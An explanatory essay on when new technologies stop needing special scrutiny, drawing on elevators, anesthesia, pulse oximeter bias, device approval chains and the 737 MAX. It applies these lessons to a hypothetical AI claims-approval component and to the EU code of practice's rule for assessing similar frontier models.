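# When a technology stops deserving special scrutiny, and the risks of normalizing it too early

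## What special scrutiny is and how it ends

People usually watch a new technology more closely than an old one. For example, a regulator may require a licence to sell it, or an employer may assign someone to watch the machine for mistakes. Most of this extra scrutiny eventually ends, either because an authority decides to end it or because people gradually stop paying attention. In both cases, it can end too early or too late.

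*Special scrutiny* means the checks people apply to a technology because it is new or poorly understood, beyond those they apply to established tools doing the same job. *Ordinary oversight* means the checks that remain for any established tool, such as maintenance, audits, incident reports and liability. *Normalization* is the shift from special scrutiny to ordinary oversight, whether or not anyone decided to make it. *Relaxation* is a deliberate decision to reduce or end special scrutiny.

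The elevator went through all of this. Operators levelled early cars by hand and worked the doors. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the first driverless elevator to 1900 and describes passengers who stepped in, saw no operator and stepped straight out. Riders were slower to accept automatic elevators than engineers were to develop them. Otis, a manufacturer, had one of the first automatic traffic control systems ready by early 1925, according to Gray, in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, yet automatic cars took more than fifty years from their invention to become ubiquitous. A 1945 strike by New York's operators, which kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, finally pushed building owners to adopt them. To reassure riders, the industry ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers pressing the buttons, and equipped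 cars with a recorded voice, a red stop button and a telephone.

A hand-run elevator needed an operator to work. On a car that could stop and level itself, an attendant would have been special scrutiny, kept aboard because riders did not yet trust the controls. Building law makes the same distinction. New York City's *Article 5*, on operating equipment, requires a competent adult operator for powered passenger elevators but exempts automatic ones, and Massachusetts waives its operator's licence requirement for automatic cars that have "the proper safeguards". Automatic elevators still receive ordinary oversight. Under the rules in the NYC Department of Buildings' *Elevator Compliance*, owners must have each elevator inspected and tested twice a year, and the firm that maintains it may not carry out the periodic inspection.

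### Four ways it ends

Special scrutiny ends when the technology passes a test, when a time limit expires, when an authority withdraws the rule, or when people stop checking without deciding to.

The Empire State Building's elevators show how a test can end special scrutiny. New York's 1911 building code capped elevators at 700 feet per minute, a limit based on what human operators could manage, according to *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021) by ASME, the American engineering society behind the country's elevator safety code. The architects wanted 1,200, so Otis installed faster elevators but ran them at the legal speed. Once the city had revised its code, Otis could reset the controls on 54 of them and have city inspectors examine them at the higher speed. A test like this bases the end of scrutiny on evidence, but only the evidence it collects. Inspecting an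 elevator at high speed doesn't show how passengers behave with no operator to turn them away. Without operators, passengers crowded in, and the 1955 edition of ASME's code had to require that passenger elevators cope with a 25 percent overload. Operators had presumably been limiting the load, though nobody had listed this as a safety function.

Time limits are simpler to run. Some drug regulators, for instance, put new medicines under extra monitoring for a set period. But the period ends regardless of how much has been learned, so a medicine that few patients took can reach the end of it with its rare side effects still unknown.

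Special scrutiny ends most visibly when a regulator withdraws a rule. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates US national banks, rescinded guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models. Special review of gene therapy ended more gradually. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up a committee in 1974 on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources, and the committee reviewed its first gene therapy protocol in 1989. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes how the committee's role shrank. An expert panel chaired by Gostin concluded that much of the research was no longer novel. From 2016, special review was mainly for protocols that had an unknown risk, preclinical data from a model of unknown value, or a delivery method whose toxicities researchers barely knew. By August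 2018 the committee had reviewed three of the 275 protocols submitted under the new rule, according to RAPS (2018), a professional body for regulatory specialists. In 2019 NIH stopped convening the committee to review gene therapy protocols and left that work to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and local review boards.

Few withdrawals are as orderly. Even so, Kahn and Mastroianni, who had both served on the committee, wrote in *Sunset on the RAC* that its job might well be done, but that nobody had settled the principles or the mechanism for deciding so. They expected that without clear criteria for ending special review, people would hesitate to begin it for the next technology. The fate of the committee's successor, an advisory panel on emerging biotechnologies, partly supports their argument. The government closed it in 2025 as part of a general efficiency drive, a reason unrelated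 to how well the biotechnologies in its remit were understood.

When people simply stop checking, no document records the date. For example, a clerk who has to countersign a machine's output might read every page in the first month but sign the whole stack unread by the twelfth, with the rule still in force and no signatures missing. Similarly, a technology can spread before anyone sets up special scrutiny. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* traces the polygraph, or lie detector, from 1921 onward. American judges demanded general acceptance among scientists, which the device could not show, and largely kept it out of court. Employers had no such requirement, and by 1983 a congressional research office estimated that those outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring. The office found only limited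 evidence that the tests worked.

### The two errors

Lifting scrutiny too early leaves harm undetected, because it often removes the check that would have detected it. Facial recognition is an extreme case, since US police forces could buy commercial systems that didn't have to meet any regulation or standard. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms, it found that almost all performed very unevenly across demographic groups. False matches were a hundred times more common for images of Black men from West Africa than for images of white men from Eastern Europe, and Issues in Science and Technology links the lack of control to several wrongful arrests of Black men.

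Organizations have a standing reason to end scrutiny too early. Gillette and Krier (1990) illustrate this in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*. A 1 percent chance of losing $100 million in ten years has an expected cost of $1 million. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that cost is worth about $385,000 today, or about $150,000 if the loss would come in twenty years. A manager who spends money to prevent the loss has no visible result to show for it, unlike a colleague who raised this year's profit.

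Keeping scrutiny too long also causes problems, beginning with wasted work. Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*, counted more than 100 local biosafety reviews in ten years for one research centre's HIV vaccines. NIH still required local review as a condition of funding for another type of vaccine, based on a canarypox virus, after more than twenty years of human use and a completed large trial had shown no sign of danger to the public. Enama and several colleagues had an interest in ending the reviews because they worked for the institute whose trials were being slowed, but the repetition is hard to defend.

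Wasted work may be the smaller harm from special scrutiny. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that treating new risks more strictly can make life more dangerous. American law, in Huber's account, mostly sets standards for old risks and screens new ones. Under a standard, a firm can carry on until an agency produces evidence of harm. Under screening, the firm must ask permission and prove safety, and the agency may refuse merely because it does not know enough. The firm must also pay for the proof, so a safe pesticide that would earn $19 million but needs $20 million of tests never reaches the agency. For old risks, the law limits how much safety can cost. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a cotton-dust standard that the workplace safety agency estimated would still leave 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter one would have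 cost the industry too much.

This matters more because most new products, as Huber pointed out, replace something rather than only adding to existing risks. The FDA banned bottles made from one plastic because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. It had no legal power to compare that danger with the danger of glass bottles, which had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year by exploding. The imbalance persists because people complain when they lose a familiar product but do not know what they missed when a better one never reaches them.

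The largest figures supporting Huber's argument come from electricity generation. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004. The comparable figures for Chernobyl, the worst accident in civilian nuclear power, are about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. These figures show how much harm an accepted method can do, but they aren't evidence that nuclear plants would have been as safe with lighter scrutiny, because the same article credits their record partly to layered safety systems and close monitoring.

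The usual reply to Huber is that people have at least measured the old risks. Huber rejects this because information is poor even about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. His answer only partly meets the objection. Even poor information about asbestos includes decades of sick workers, whereas nobody has yet had time to fall ill from a new chemical. Gillette and Krier, responding directly to Huber, add that the hazards of modern technologies are often slow to appear, spread thinly over many victims and impossible to reverse. Some combine a tiny probability with a catastrophic result, so people can learn very little about them from a few years without an accident.

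They also see pressure on regulators from both sides. An official who approves a harmful drug gets more blame than one who delays a useful drug, which encourages regulators to keep scrutiny too long. But producers are better organized than the people their products might harm, and over the years they tend to weaken strict rules. For a decision about a single technology, Huber seems right that the proper comparison is with whatever it replaces. The reply is relevant to how far to trust that comparison when one technology has a long record and the other has a short one.

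### Control, knowledge and invisibility

Waiting for a longer record also carries a risk, because a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and scholars call it the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his original statement that early on, people know too little about a technology's harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and that by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder because firms build on the technology, workers train for it, and the people who profit from it organize to keep it.

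Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct, such as many small units over a few huge ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds the dilemma mildest where a new device does its damage through familiar mechanisms, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. The dilemma is more severe for diffuse and loosely defined capabilities, which describes general-purpose AI fairly well.

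Another approach is to begin with strict rules and loosen them later. In the mid-1970s, biologists called for a voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments before any accident had happened. NIH guidelines followed in June 1976, and in February 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted stricter rules. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict early rules need not stop a field from growing. The weak point of this approach is the loosening, since those same NIH guidelines were the source of the repeated vaccine reviews that Enama and colleagues counted decades later. Loosening also creates its own Collingridge problem, because an organization that dismisses its checkers loses their skills and has to rebuild them if it reverses the decision.

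It may also stop noticing the technology. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), a study of a software system built for a scattered community of geneticists, describes infrastructure as becoming visible when it breaks. While a server or a bridge works, its users think about the task it lets them do. *Now You See It* (2021) disputes that breakdown is so revealing, because technologies keep working only through constant maintenance and repair. This is a good objection, since the inspector who tests an elevator notices it even when its riders don't. After normalization, then, it matters whether anyone still has the job of inspecting the technology, and an AI model built into an office workflow can easily have many users without anyone assigned to check it.

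### The claims component

In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI component to approve routine claims. An AI component is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and permissions it has in a particular system. This claims component handles 10,000 claims a month, and at first a person checks each one. The insurer tolerates one seriously wrong payment in 1,000, or ten a month.

If each check takes five minutes, checking takes about 830 hours a month, roughly the work of five full-time staff. If the component makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 claims, those five people are there to catch one bad payment a month. If it makes one in 200, there are fifty to catch each month, and ending the checks could let 600 a year through. Customers who receive too little will complain, but those who receive too much mostly will not, so complaints would understate the damage. Huber's point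 also applies if experienced staff working alone get one claim in 400 seriously wrong and the component gets one in 1,000 wrong, because holding work back from the component then causes extra mistakes. Nobody at the insurer knows at the start which of these situations they are in.

Finding out takes several steps, and their order matters. The insurer has to learn what has actually kept payments safe so far, define exactly which work no longer needs the special check, and decide how much trouble-free use is enough. It can then lift the checks in stages, set conditions for bringing them back, and make sure that people can still step in. After that, it has to compare predictions with outcomes and watch for abilities the component did not have at approval. Someone must also have the authority to make these decisions, and the insurer needs to know who will have to prove a fault if a payment goes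 wrong.

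## Finding out what made a technology safe: anesthesia

Before the insurer removes a check, it needs to know whether that check has been preventing harm. A technology's good safety record also depends on the people, rules and equipment around it, and if one of those was preventing harm, removing it brings the harm back. Anesthesia's death rate fell enormously, but several safeguards were introduced during the decline, and researchers still can't say how much each one contributed.

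### From ether to a measured death rate

On 16 October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon operated on a tumour in the man's neck. A year later James Young Simpson introduced chloroform in Edinburgh. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old having a toenail removed, died under chloroform two minutes after the operation began. According to APSF (1999), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, her doctor had no monitor beyond perhaps a finger on her pulse, knew little about how chloroform acted or how to revive her, and had no expert to call on.

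Anesthesia kept spreading despite deaths like Greener's. In 1853 the physician John Snow, who had written up her case, gave chloroform to Queen Victoria during childbirth. Patients and surgeons accepted anesthesia within about a decade, before anyone had a reliable figure for how often it killed.

It took another century to get a good estimate of the death rate from anesthesia. Beecher and Todd (1954), in *Study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952, and judged the primary cause of each. About 1 in 75 patients died, including 1 in 95 who died from their underlying disease. They attributed 224 deaths primarily to anesthesia, or about 1 in 2,680 patients.

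Recent estimates for industrial countries are between 7.3 and 8.2 anesthesia deaths per million, or roughly one in 120,000 to 140,000. Beecher and Todd's rate was about 370 per million, so the risk seems to have fallen by a factor of 45 or 50. The comparison is rough because the higher modern figure is for deaths per surgical discharge from American hospitals, while the lower one is for otherwise healthy patients having planned operations. Researchers also define anesthesia deaths differently. Some count only deaths caused by anesthesia alone, some add deaths to which it contributed, and others count only preventable ones. These differences could change the factor considerably, but they probably can't fully account for a fall this large.

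### What changed

The cause of the deaths was harder to establish than their number. Beecher and Todd saw a much higher death rate among patients who received muscle relaxants such as curare, then fairly new in surgery, and suspected that the drugs themselves were toxic. Later anesthesiologists mostly blamed poor support of breathing, since a paralysed patient can't breathe unaided. Avoiding the drugs is the right safeguard if they are toxic, but if poor breathing support caused the deaths, the safeguard is to watch patients' breathing, and avoiding the drugs gives up their benefits needlessly.

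In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues published a study of anesthesia that used the critical incident technique, a method from military aviation. They asked anesthesia staff to describe mistakes and near misses, whether or not a patient had come to harm. Most involved human error rather than broken equipment. For example, staff failed to notice that a breathing circuit had disconnected, turned the wrong gas control, or picked up the wrong syringe. Near misses are far more common than deaths, so a hospital can learn from them much sooner.

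For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anesthesiologists reviewed 1,175 closed malpractice claims from 17 insurers and asked whether additional monitoring would have prevented the injury. They thought it would have helped in just under a third of the 1,097 claims that had enough information to judge, mostly through pulse oximetry and capnography used together. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the reviewers knew how each case had ended and could credit a device that had not existed when the accident happened. They also saw only the patients whose care led to a claim, with no count of similar operations that had gone well.

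The two devices detect different failures. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's exhaled breath. If a breathing tube slips out or goes into the gullet, the carbon dioxide reading drops sharply within a few breaths, whereas oxygen in the blood may take minutes to fall. But the capnograph reading can look normal while the patient breathes a mixture with too little oxygen, which the oximeter will show. Both devices improved on watching the patient, because even skilled observers can't reliably see a shortage of oxygen until saturation drops below about 80 percent.

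Other safeguards prevented mistakes instead of detecting them. Manufacturers gave each gas its own fittings so that a nitrous oxide hose would not attach to an oxygen inlet. They also linked the gas controls so that nobody could reduce the oxygen below a safe share of the mixture. Hospitals replaced chloroform and ether with better drugs, and anesthesia became a specialty with its own training and examinations.

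Hospitals then began setting rules for monitoring patients under anesthesia. Harvard's malpractice insurer, which the university's own institutions ran, wanted to know how many serious accidents were preventable. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) describes how the insurer's questions led a committee from nine anesthesia departments to write minimum standards, which the hospitals adopted in mid-1985 and published in 1986. Someone qualified had to stay in the room throughout and take blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. Staff also had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, and use alarms for a disconnected breathing circuit and for low oxygen in the gas supply. Oximetry and capnography were acceptable ways to meet the rules, but the standards did not at first require either.

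According to Eichhorn, no such detailed and mandatory standards had existed before, and the resistance the committee expected never came. Money was probably one reason. APSF's *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* recommends monitoring as a backup to a doctor's vigilance and points to the multimillion-dollar awards that followed accidents in which patients had gone without oxygen.

### Why the accident counts do not identify a cause

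Eichhorn later looked for an effect of the standards in cases reported to the insurer. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* describes 11 major accidents due solely to anesthesia in more than a million cases at the nine hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen. Only one of the 11 accidents happened after the hospitals adopted the standards.

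The difference was not statistically significant. About a quarter of the period came after the standards, so if the caseload was steady and the risk did not change, about three of the 11 accidents would fall in that quarter on average. One or none would fall there by chance about a fifth of the time.

Data on more accidents would have made the fall more certain without explaining it. In the same years, oximeters spread through hospitals, equipment improved, and departments worried about lawsuits presumably watched their patients more closely whatever the rules required. Eichhorn had no comparison group of similar hospitals without the standards, so the counts can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the devices or the extra attention. A hospital that wanted to drop the five-minute blood pressure rule because it now owned oximeters could not have used the counts to judge whether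 that was safe.

A randomized trial can separate these effects, because chance decides who gets the device. In a Danish trial published in 1993, Moller and colleagues assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have pulse oximetry or go without it during the operation and in the recovery room. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the oximetry group. Signs that the heart muscle was short of blood appeared in 12 patients with oximetry and 26 without. But oximetry did not reduce deaths or postoperative complications. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed this trial and the few others and found no evidence that the device improved patients' outcomes.

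The trials support the view that oximeters do little to prevent common complications, since Cochrane, the organization that publishes such reviews, considers the trials large enough to have shown a reduction. But they were too small to show an effect on rare accidents. At Harvard's rate of about 11 major accidents per million cases, one would expect a quarter of one accident among all the Danish patients.

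The trial also measured only what oximetry added to other safeguards, since patients without an oximeter still had trained staff and other monitoring. Cochrane notes that the device might matter more in places with less comprehensive care. When safeguards overlap, removing one can look harmless because the others catch the same mistakes. A hospital could test each safeguard this way and find no difference every time, yet removing them all could still kill patients.

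Keeping a monitor also means that false alarms take nurses away from other work. In one study of 123 patients recovering from anesthesia, 77 percent of the oximeter alarms were false. It is still reasonable to keep oximeters, because they are cheap and might prevent catastrophic accidents. But the argument for them relies on physiology and reviews of past accidents, because the trials did not show that patients ended up better off.

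### Patients relaxed while the rules tightened

By the time Harvard wrote its standards, people had accepted anesthesia for more than a century. Many were still nervous before an operation, and a 1982 American television documentary about anesthesia accidents alarmed viewers. But patients kept having operations, and very few would have known how often anyone was supposed to take their blood pressure. Anesthesiologists and insurers, who saw the accidents, were the ones who demanded closer monitoring. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards later in 1986 and went on to require oximetry.

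Professionals therefore checked anesthesia more as the public came to see it as normal, and patients could think about it less partly because of those checks. Nobody now treats general anesthesia as an experiment, so in that sense special scrutiny did end, but the ordinary oversight that replaced it is far stricter than anything Hannah Greener's doctor did. If an AI component's users have stopped worrying about it, that is very weak evidence that it is safe and a poor reason to relax checks on it, since patients had stopped worrying about anesthesia when it was killing one in 2,680 of them.

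### How the pulse oximeter escaped checking

Professionals can also stop worrying too early, including about their own safety equipment. The pulse oximeter became one of the most trusted instruments in the hospital even though it overestimated blood oxygen in many patients with darker skin.

The error is possible because an oximeter doesn't measure oxygen directly. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and compares how much of each the blood absorbs, which depends on how much oxygen the haemoglobin carries. To convert that ratio into a percentage, the manufacturer lowers volunteers' oxygen levels, measures the oxygen in samples of their arterial blood, and stores in the device how the ratio relates to those measurements. The volunteers in the early years were probably almost all white, and the accuracy of every later reading depends on the patient's finger affecting the light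 in the same way as theirs.

An early warning came from a 1990 study of critically ill patients on ventilators, in which oximeters were off by more than four percentage points in 27 percent of comparisons with blood samples for Black patients and 11 percent for white patients. *Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991) tested 33 young Black men on exercise bicycles while they breathed gas that simulated altitudes of up to 4,000 metres, and describes itself as the first study to address the question specifically. Some other investigators found no such error, so for a time doctors could reasonably have been unsure whether it existed.

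*Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (2005) provided better controlled evidence. It compared readings from three oximeters with blood samples from 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin. When true oxygen saturation was between 60 and 70 percent, the devices read an average of 3.56 points too high for the dark-skinned group and 0.37 points too high for the light-skinned group. The gap grew as saturation fell, when accurate readings matter most. One of the three models showed the gap at every level of saturation. *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007) later tested 36 people with different types of probe.

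Most hospitals carried on as before until 2020, when Covid-19 made oximeter readings central to decisions about who needed oxygen or a bed. That December, Sjoding and colleagues published an analysis of hospital records that paired patients' oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of each other. They counted how often the blood test showed a true saturation below 88 percent when the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, a range that would reassure many doctors.

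| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, January to July 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014 to 2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Oximeters therefore missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients. But the records gave each patient's race, which is a poor measure of skin tone, and a patient's oxygen can change in ten minutes. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) describes an experiment that avoided both problems by lowering volunteers' oxygen under controlled conditions and recording their skin pigment. When blood flow to the finger was weak, the oximeters missed low oxygen in 1.1 percent of cases for light skin, 8.2 percent for medium skin and 21.1 percent for dark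 skin. Weak blood flow is common in very sick patients, but manufacturers test their devices on healthy volunteers.

*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) points out that subtracting a few points from Black patients' readings would make sense only if racial groups differed solely in their average error. Aiming for a higher reading can bring a different problem. In the 1990 study, a target of 95 percent protected Black patients from low oxygen but left some of them with far more oxygen than they needed, which can damage the lungs.

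The error lasted so long partly because oximeters replaced some of the blood tests that could have exposed it. Hospitals used to measure a patient's oxygen level by drawing arterial blood, and several studies found that they drew less of it once oximeters arrived, which spared patients needles and saved money. No one ever decided that oximeters no longer needed checking in dark-skinned patients. The device worked well enough for most people, and nobody was obliged to act on the studies that found the error.

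Regulators have been slow to respond. FDA guidance from 2013 recommended that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on at least two volunteers with dark skin, or 15 percent of the group if that was more. When there are so few, a good average for the whole group can hide large errors in their readings. The agency warned about accuracy and skin pigment in 2021. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* lists the later steps as two studies the agency funded in 2022, meetings of outside advisers in 2022 and 2024, and a discussion paper in between. MedTech Dive reported that the agency missed its target of publishing draft guidance in its 2024 fiscal year. The draft came out in January 2025.

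The draft recommends testing across the range of skin tones and a prominent label for devices that pass. It also covers oximeters already on sale. Undark (2025) reported that a manufacturer could submit performance data for review within 30 days, and that the FDA proposed to publish a list of reviewed devices. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarizes a commentary by Lipnick and colleagues, who welcomed the draft but warned that it could cause unintended harm unless the agency refined it.

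The FDA's guidance on pulse oximeters was still a draft in 2026. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed oximeters on its "Under Construction" list, below both of its priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in October the agency made finalizing the guidance a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, to be published if resources permit. Some manufacturers are not waiting for the final version, including Philips, which reports a typical error of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones for its new sensor, according to Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. An overall figure can still obscure differences between groups, so a hospital choosing a sensor should ask for the error in each group.

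### What to ask about an AI component

Before relaxing scrutiny of the claims component, the insurer needs to know which safeguards produced its good record and which of them the relaxation would remove. Suppose two seriously wrong payments a month go out after a person has checked them, well under the insurer's limit of ten. If the checkers stop another forty a month, the component alone makes 42, and ending the checks would take the insurer to more than four times its limit. If they stop only one, the checks add little. The payment record is the same in both cases, so the insurer has to examine what the checkers changed, over a long enough period that a low count is not just luck.

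It should then list everything else that has kept payments safe. This may include a cap on the amount the component can approve, a filter that sends unusual claims to staff, and fraud software that screens payments afterwards. Checkers may also do undocumented work, such as reporting a confusing form so that someone can fix the component's instructions, and they stay practised enough to take over if it fails. Ending the human check and raising the cap at the same time weakens two safeguards, each of which may have limited the harm when the other failed. Evidence that either change is harmless alone does not show that both are harmless together.

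The checkers' corrections may be a poor measure of the component's mistakes, because a person who sees its answer first may simply agree with it. The log would then show few corrections however many mistakes there were. To check for this, experienced staff can decide a random sample of claims without seeing the component's answers, much as a laboratory tests arterial blood without relying on the oximeter. The insurer should compare their decisions with the component's separately for different kinds of claim and customer, because a serious error in a small group barely changes the average. It should keep making this comparison even if it relaxes the routine checks.

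## Defining exactly what no longer needs special scrutiny

Once the insurer knows which safeguards matter, it has to write down what the relaxation covers. Good results are evidence about one version of a technology doing particular work, and they may not carry over to other versions or uses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Epic, a maker of medical records software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. The test records included that information, but hospitals need an early warning before anyone has prescribed treatment.

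### What to record

An AI component's *operating conditions* are the uses, users, inputs, tools and permissions under which people gathered the evidence of its safety. A relaxation of scrutiny should cover those conditions and one exact version of the component, because suppliers often sell several versions under one name. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), part of a voluntary EU code for AI developers, notes that versions of the same model can differ in their tuning, tools and safety measures. It also counts new tools, or more computing power for each answer, as changes that can alter what a model can do. The EU code's standard form for documenting models includes the version, approved uses and required software, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

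The insurer's record might look like this.

| Item | Claims component at approval | Example of a change the relaxation doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated release, with a fixed limit on computing per answer | A newer release under the same name |
| Instructions | Version 12 of the insurer's instructions | New rules for water damage |
| Tools | Policy database and claims history, both read-only | Web search or email |
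| Permissions | Approve payments of up to $2,000 | Refusing claims or changing bank details |
| Users | Trained staff in one claims team | Customers using it directly |
| Inputs | English forms, photos and receipts for broken windscreens and household goods | Injury claims |
| Volume | Up to 10,000 claims a month | A storm that brings in 30,000 |
| Consequences of error | A wrong payment of up to $2,000, which staff can usually correct | A payment method that staff cannot reverse |

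Volume and consequences are easy to leave out of the record because neither describes the component itself. But if the component gets one claim in 1,000 seriously wrong, a storm that triples the volume turns ten bad payments a month into thirty. Under the present $2,000 cap, ten bad payments cost at most $20,000. Raising the cap to $20,000 would increase that maximum to $200,000, even if the component made no more mistakes. The record should also name the other safeguards that the relaxed scrutiny relies on.

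The record can also be too strict. If correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions brought back 830 hours of checking a month, staff would soon stop reporting corrections. The insurer should decide in advance which changes are trivial and who may classify them.

### Approval by resemblance

A precise record goes out of date when the supplier releases a new version. Repeating every test is expensive, so regulators and companies often approve the new version because it resembles an old one. This is reasonable when little has changed and the old version has performed well. It can fail when small differences add up over many approvals or the comparison omits something new.

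The American 510(k) route for medical devices, through which the FDA cleared Philips's new oximeter sensor, shows how differences can add up from one device to the next. A manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that was legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Manufacturers usually don't need a clinical trial. The predicate may have reached the market by resembling an older device, in a chain that can go back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the system. Those devices could serve as predicates even though no regulator had reviewed them before they went on sale.

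Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg followed one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The implant was DePuy's ASR XL, in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. Its ancestry spanned 95 devices and more than fifty years, including early metal-on-metal hips that had gone out of use after many failed. DePuy could sell the ASR XL without first testing it in a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010, when records from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

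The same thing could happen to the claims component without anyone making an obviously bad decision. Suppose it starts with five seriously wrong payments a month, and the insurer accepts any update that is at most 10 percent worse than the version before. If each update is 10 percent worse, the first adds only half a payment a month, but after the eighth the total is 10.7, above the insurer's limit of ten. If the insurer had applied the same 10 percent rule but compared each version with the original, it would have rejected the second update.

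Comparing the Boeing 737 MAX with the original 737 would not have been enough to establish what needed special scrutiny. The first 737 won approval in 1967, and in 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the MAX as a variant of the same aircraft. The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the nose rose in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move that part of the tail about four times as far. The FAA staff who decided on pilot training didn't know about the extension to lower speeds when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

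Boeing had a commercial reason to stress the resemblance, because pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Most of the MAX was similar to older 737s, but MCAS as Boeing built it had no counterpart in them. An updated claims component could present the same problem if it read forms as accurately as the old one but could also write and run its own programs. Its error rate on old claims would look fine, so a reviewer should first ask what the new version can do that the old one could not, and then how well it does the old work.

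### The EU's rule for similar models

The most explicit rule of this kind for frontier models, the most advanced AI models, is Appendix 2 of Samwald and colleagues' safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code was published on 10 July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its signatories.

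Under the chapter, a developer fully assesses a model's systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale, before putting the model on the market. Every assessment must consider weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model. The developer tests for each risk, decides whether it is acceptable and reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules.

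Appendix 2 reduces this work for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the purpose using Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If a company trains all three together, shows that Opus is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it can focus most of its effort on Opus.

The older model in the comparison is the "safe reference model". It must either have been through the full assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models, but a developer using another company's model needs access to everything a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters. Finally, the developer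 must have no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it passes three tests:

1. The developer has looked for risks and does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause this kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick standard tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
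3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher.

On the second and third tests, the developer has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference.

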